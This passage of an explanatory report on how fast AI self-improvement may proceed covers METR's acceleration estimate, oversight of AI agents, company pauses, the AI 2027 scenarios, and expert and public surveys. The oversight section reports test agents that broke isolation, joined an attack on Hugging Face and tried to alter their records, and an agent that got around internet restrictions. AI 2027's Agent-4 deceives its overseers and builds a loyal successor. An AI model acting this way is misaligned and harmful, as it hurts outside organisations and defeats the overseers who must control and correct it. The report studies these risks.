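There are other reasons to be cautious. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later figure look more impressive.

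Staff gave far higher estimates in informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. By Redwood's conversion, a true gain of that size should have more than doubled the company's pace. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or something other than their own speed was limiting the research.

The result also depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The company had previously estimated a speedup of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could have argued for a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

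Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from the public report. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of it was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might teach competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR. The nonprofit takes no payment from AI companies, though it relies on them for access to their models. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased their conclusion.

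Anthropic has conflicting incentives. When METR published its report, the company was preparing to go public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. The same news could also invite regulation, particularly since, under Anthropic's safety policy, a dramatic acceleration is a warning sign.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest pace the research sustained before AI contributed much to it, provided that AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra works at METR but did not see the uncensored report. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

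Anthropic partly agreed a few days later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expects to build. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading.

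A doubled pace is well short of an intelligence explosion. Three years of progress would still take 18 months, and compressing them into six months would require a sixfold speedup. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding, but she calls this a naive extrapolation. One doubling isn't enough to predict how long the next will take. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next 12 months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

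METR's finding also doesn't show whether better AI could keep accelerating progress without more chips or people, the question Cunningham and colleagues had asked in July, because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the period, though no faster than before. A company can therefore get a great deal of help from AI before the self-improvement loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

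### Whether people can still oversee the systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and got onto the internet without permission, and about 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

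The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until the 20th, a week after the attack ended. AI does not change much in a week at today's pace. If progress were fifty times faster, that week would bring about a year's worth of today's progress, and OpenAI might already have used the misbehaving agents to build their successors.

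Investigators from METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. This is less alarming than a plan to seize power, but the agents still harmed an outside company for a trivial goal. The test had asked them to use hacking skills, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary research. Such incidents were not limited to OpenAI, as Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

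According to Anthropic's monitoring figures, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the internal platform its staff use most. An automated monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked over 21,000 actions. A second system picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people looked at about 50 of them.

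The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave, or that the monitor misses many violations. A more informative figure would be the share of deliberately planted violations that the monitor catches. People could not read all 100,000 transcripts, so the system depends on software picking the right 50 for them to read.

Overseers can also learn about a model from the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI reported that this reasoning had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September. If the trend continues, companies will have to rely more on what systems do and less on clues about why they do it. That would make it harder to catch an agent before it does something wrong.

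Staff can lose track of the work even when the AI behaves well. Claude now produces code so fast that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. One employee described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing. Anthropic also uses Claude to review code, and found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

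AI has also helped with safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem similar to the one people would have supervising a superintelligence. The researchers measured how well the weak model did alone and how well the strong one did when trained on correct answers, then tested how much of the gap between these scores a better training method could close. If the scores were 60 and 80 percent, for example, a method that closed half the gap would reach 70 percent.

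Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up safety research when there is a clear score to improve, which much of alignment research lacks.

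Safety research also gets a small share of Anthropic's computing power for AI research. In a sample week in July it got about 6 percent, or 12 percent counting only research driven by AI. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, notes the company's caveat that safety work often takes a lot of time but less computing power. One therefore can't tell from the percentage whether Anthropic is doing enough, though changes in it over several years might be informative.

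### Whether companies can slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused most training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools. Some press reports attribute this pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September, others to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also reportedly shelved the public release of a newer model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

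These pauses show that a company can act quickly after it sees a failure, even to its own disadvantage. They are weaker evidence that it could do so during a fast takeoff, when the first serious failure might be irreversible. Each company also decided for itself when to pause and resume.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down and governments to regulate it. Days earlier an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary describes the response in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doubted that the whole industry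 needed to slow down, and he wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI among the supporters of Amodei's call and Huang among its opponents, even though Altman and Huang both wanted companies to manage the pace themselves. People who agree that AI should slow down may therefore disagree about who should slow it down.

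Anthropic kept developing new models while it waited for others to agree. It finished training one internal model in August or September and another in September or October. METR's estimate that the pace doubled is an average over a year, so it cannot show whether the company slowed down for a few weeks after the essay.

Anthropic had said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It argued that a company that stopped alone would mostly change who was in the lead. But if every company sets the same condition, none will stop until somebody builds a system for checking the others, which Anthropic admits would be hard. The companies would also have to agree on what should trigger a pause, what should end it and who should judge.

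On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes stronger measures. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities may grow in a given period, as Ord also suggests, and prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres. Independent auditors could work inside AI companies, much as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. Anthropic has already promised to let outside evaluators do this. The paper's authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so the proposals have some support inside the companies, though this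 does not commit either employer to them. The paper also warns that a government could abuse such powers by holding back every company except a favourite.

A speed limit on AI development would require a way to measure progress. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Pachocki argues that perplexity will stay useful as ordinary benchmarks become too easy, although, as with GPT-3, it doesn't show in advance which new abilities will appear.

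Perplexity would have missed a lot of past progress. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI greatly improved its models through later stages of training, especially by teaching them to reason at length. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed all of these improvements. Companies also divide text into pieces in different ways, so their scores are hard to compare.

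Benchmarks cover more of what models can do, but companies could choose tests that make their progress look slower. If a government had capped growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores at the pace before October 2025, the company would have had to cut its recent pace by almost half. A cap would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, since these can speed up research long before their release.

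## Scenario exercises, expert surveys and public polls

METR could estimate how fast Anthropic was moving, but nobody can measure a takeoff that hasn't happened. Forecasters have instead written detailed scenarios and acted out crises, and pollsters have asked experts and the public what they expect and want. These methods organise people's judgement, and the results often depend on how the people running them frame the problem.

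### How "AI 2027" was written

Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with four others, said on the AXRP podcast (*50*, 2026) that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. They worked one period at a time, asking at each stage what would probably happen next. They revised it with the help of about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

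The first version of AI 2027 ended with human extinction, which prompted a second, more hopeful ending from the same starting point. The two endings diverge in October 2027, when researchers find evidence that the AI system Agent-4 has been deceiving them. A committee of about ten company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because a Chinese project is only months behind. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, which wins people's trust and kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside experts and replaces it with systems whose written reasoning people can read. Those systems lead to an aligned superintelligence in 2028.

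Both endings are therefore fast takeoffs. They differ mainly in whether people keep control, and in the slowdown ending very few people might have it. An aligned superintelligence obeys someone, and in this story it obeys the committee because the committee's members already run the project. The blogger Scott Alexander, another co-author, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that power would by default go to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the executive branch. He expects them to be too divided for a harsh dictatorship but still calls the result "technofeudalism".

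A scenario tests whether a sequence of events is coherent, not how probable it is. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has an 11 percent chance of coming true. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts the way defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on its probability.

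In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. Most qualitative predictions were on track, but the measurable quantities had advanced at only about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 30 months between publication and the committee's decision would become about 46, moving the decision to early 2029.

The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028 when the scenario came out, although he still considered 2027 the most likely single year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By August 2026 the timelines had shortened slightly, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites another update, from November,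 whose title describes the explosion as likely in 2027 "after all". Forecasters should be willing to revise, but swings this large within two years show that no single date deserves much weight. The grading also covers only the early, ordinary part of the scenario, so it provides no evidence about whether a system like Agent-4 would deceive its makers, or what a committee would do if it found out.

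### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play roles such as the American president, the head of an AI company or the AI itself, and respond to events that the organisers introduce. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, over four years. The organisers observed that races between players made the situation less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these were hard to maintain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a rival can take the lead through theft.

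RAND has run a related exercise in which players advised the president during a wave of deadly cyberattacks. They first had to work out whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI system was responsible, because the right response to one could be disastrous against another. In a fast takeoff, officials might have to choose a response before they knew who or what was responsible.

Scenario exercises can reveal a missing plan or an unclear chain of command. They can't show how fast AI will improve, because the organisers decide that in advance. The players also face no real consequences if they fail. A more informative experiment would randomly assign groups to play the same crisis over either six months or ten years of simulated time, then compare how often the groups in each condition kept control.

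### What researchers expect after human-level AI

Surveys of AI researchers have long suggested that most expect a slow takeoff. In a survey that Müller and Bostrom (2025) carried out in 2012 and 2013 and describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and 75 percent within thirty. On average, respondents saw about a one-in-three chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

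AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading conferences four times since 2016. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which 352 researchers answered. The median estimate was again a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of high-level machine intelligence. That is a demanding starting point, so some of the takeoff might happen before the two years begin.

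Researchers were much less sceptical when asked a different question. In its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Just over half of those asked thought the argument had about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. However, it is easier to agree that something could happen than to predict that it will, and five years is much longer than the weeks or months discussed in debates about fast takeoff. The survey therefore shows that many researchers take the feedback loop seriously, but not that half of them expect a fast takeoff.

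### Bad outcomes and the preferred pace

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 percent. It asked other respondents for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. The second outcome is included in the first and cannot be more likely, so the wording must have affected the answers, perhaps by making it easier to imagine what could go wrong.

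AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question about extinction or loss of power had risen to 10 percent, with a mean of 18.3 percent. Researchers now gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2061 in the first survey. They put the full automation of all occupations at 2098, still more than half a century later.

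AI Impacts addressed this debate most directly when it asked researchers what global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the latest survey, 34 percent chose a faster rate, 29 percent the current rate and 34 percent a slower one. In 2023, 38 percent chose faster and 35 percent slower. Support for "much slower" has grown from 5 to 9 percent. Many of these researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe, but they disagree about whether slower progress would be better.

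Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the coverage of the 2023 results. Researchers who are worried about AI may be more likely to respond to such surveys. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 team checked response rates and found them similar in most groups, though this can't show what non-respondents think. The latest sample probably includes too few staff of leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

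People can also take a risk seriously without thinking about it much. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Their answers show what is on their minds, which is different from how likely they think a catastrophe is when a survey asks about one directly.

More recent surveys are smaller or less well documented. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in October 2026. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. About 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and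 catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development. The two articles may describe the same survey, with the larger figure including people who want a complete stop.

In the Cybernews survey, 26 percent of researchers said that recursive self-improvement already exists. Anthropic had just reported that people were still involved in all of its AI research, so these respondents presumably meant a looser form of self-improvement.

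### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel collects repeated forecasts over three years from the same AI experts, as well as from superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, and members of the public. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition required AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, which is closer to superintelligence than many definitions of AGI.

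The institute first reported in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI curing cancers and completing years of research in days. But it had asked the experts what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of events. An expert who was certain that 23 percent would choose "rapid" and that most would choose something slower would also have answered 23 percent. The institute corrected the announcement after criticism on the EA Forum.

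Definitions matter just as much in a study that MIT researchers published in June 2026. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes how 272 experts rated 24 risks in three anonymous rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so the result implies much less about human survival than the headline suggests.

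### Interviews about automated research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked more directly about the self-improvement loop. The group included 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies and nine academics. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

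The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would magnify every other danger. In 17, researchers feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or regulate it. Six mentioned concentration of power. Of the 20 researchers with a clear view on releases, half expected companies to keep research-capable AI for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release it publicly.

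Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail, and academics said companies have to impress investors. One academic feared that colleagues who talked about an intelligence explosion would seem like cranks. Company staff may know more about recent progress, but people who already expect rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies.

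The figures are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through recommendations or personal contacts. Claude, an AI model, sorted many of the answers into categories. The study is more useful for the reasons people gave. Even supporters of "red lines" doubted that anyone could define or enforce them, and several sceptics preferred requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does.

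### How accurate the experts have been

Experts have badly underestimated some kinds of progress. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast was that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, in about 2050. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, on which the best human score was 90. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

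But some forecasts expected progress too soon. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, which didn't happen. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for its first year than occurred. The record is a reason to expect surprises in mathematics and programming, the skills most useful for automating AI research. It is weaker evidence that the whole economy will change sooner than experts think.

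We can't tell from any of these results whether experts are good at judging the chance of extinction. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI to check its methods against. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the risk of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent. That was well below the medians in the latest AI Impacts survey, though that survey's question also covers permanent loss of power and has no deadline.

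### What the public wants

Americans are more worried about AI than experts are. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center report in which 56 percent of AI experts, but 17 percent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In 71 percent of LEAP's forecasts, the public expected less progress than experts did.

In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo News, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent said somewhat or very likely, and 63 percent said the same about AI escaping human control. The question set no deadline, and "somewhat likely" could mean 10 percent to one person and 60 percent to another. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

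The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it, polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until they had proved it safe and controllable. That group includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would welcome superintelligence after enough testing. Only 5 percent of those polled wanted development to go as fast as possible.

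A sponsor's views don't always explain a poll's results. Gallup ran a 2025 poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. Yet 80 percent of respondents preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, published after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. In that poll, 83 percent of Americans supported regulating AI or slowing it down, and 65 percent wanted American companies to pace development even without an agreement with China.

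### The question that surveys leave out

The table shows why the public's answers are hard to compare with researchers' answers. The difference between them therefore doesn't establish that the public wants a slower pace far more than researchers do.

| Survey | Respondents | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | Slower AI progress for five years | 34% |
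| Cybernews, 2026 | AI researchers | Slow the most advanced systems | Nearly 40% |
| Gallup, 2025 | American adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | American adults | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | Americans | Regulate AI or slow it down | 83% |

The public polls included safety or regulation as an answer, while AI Impacts asked researchers only about speed. Researchers might well have chosen safety rules too if given the option, since 72 percent of them wanted more AI safety research. The 83 percent would also include people who support regulating deepfakes but want faster progress in medical AI.

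None of these surveys includes a question on whether a takeoff of months would be worse than a transition that people direct over years. A preference about the next five years is a poor substitute, because someone who agrees with Bostrom might want faster progress now and a pause once AGI exists. Someone else might want slower progress but trust an AI company more than a government to set the pace.

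Even experts who agree on when AGI will arrive may disagree about what would follow. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that this is now the main source of disagreement about AI risk. Suppose that in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists. People who expect a fast takeoff think it could produce centuries' worth of new technology within months. Those who expect a slow one think this would take years, and many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, if at all. They could all give the same answer to a question about whether AI progress will be faster or slower, and mean very different things by it.

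Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions, which show how a forecast changes depending on what people do. A survey on AI takeoff could describe four transitions, each lasting either six months or ten years and led by either elected governments or a single company. Each expert would estimate the chances of extinction, permanent dictatorship and widespread prosperity in every case. Comparing the answers would show how much experts think the outcome depends on speed and how much on who is in charge.
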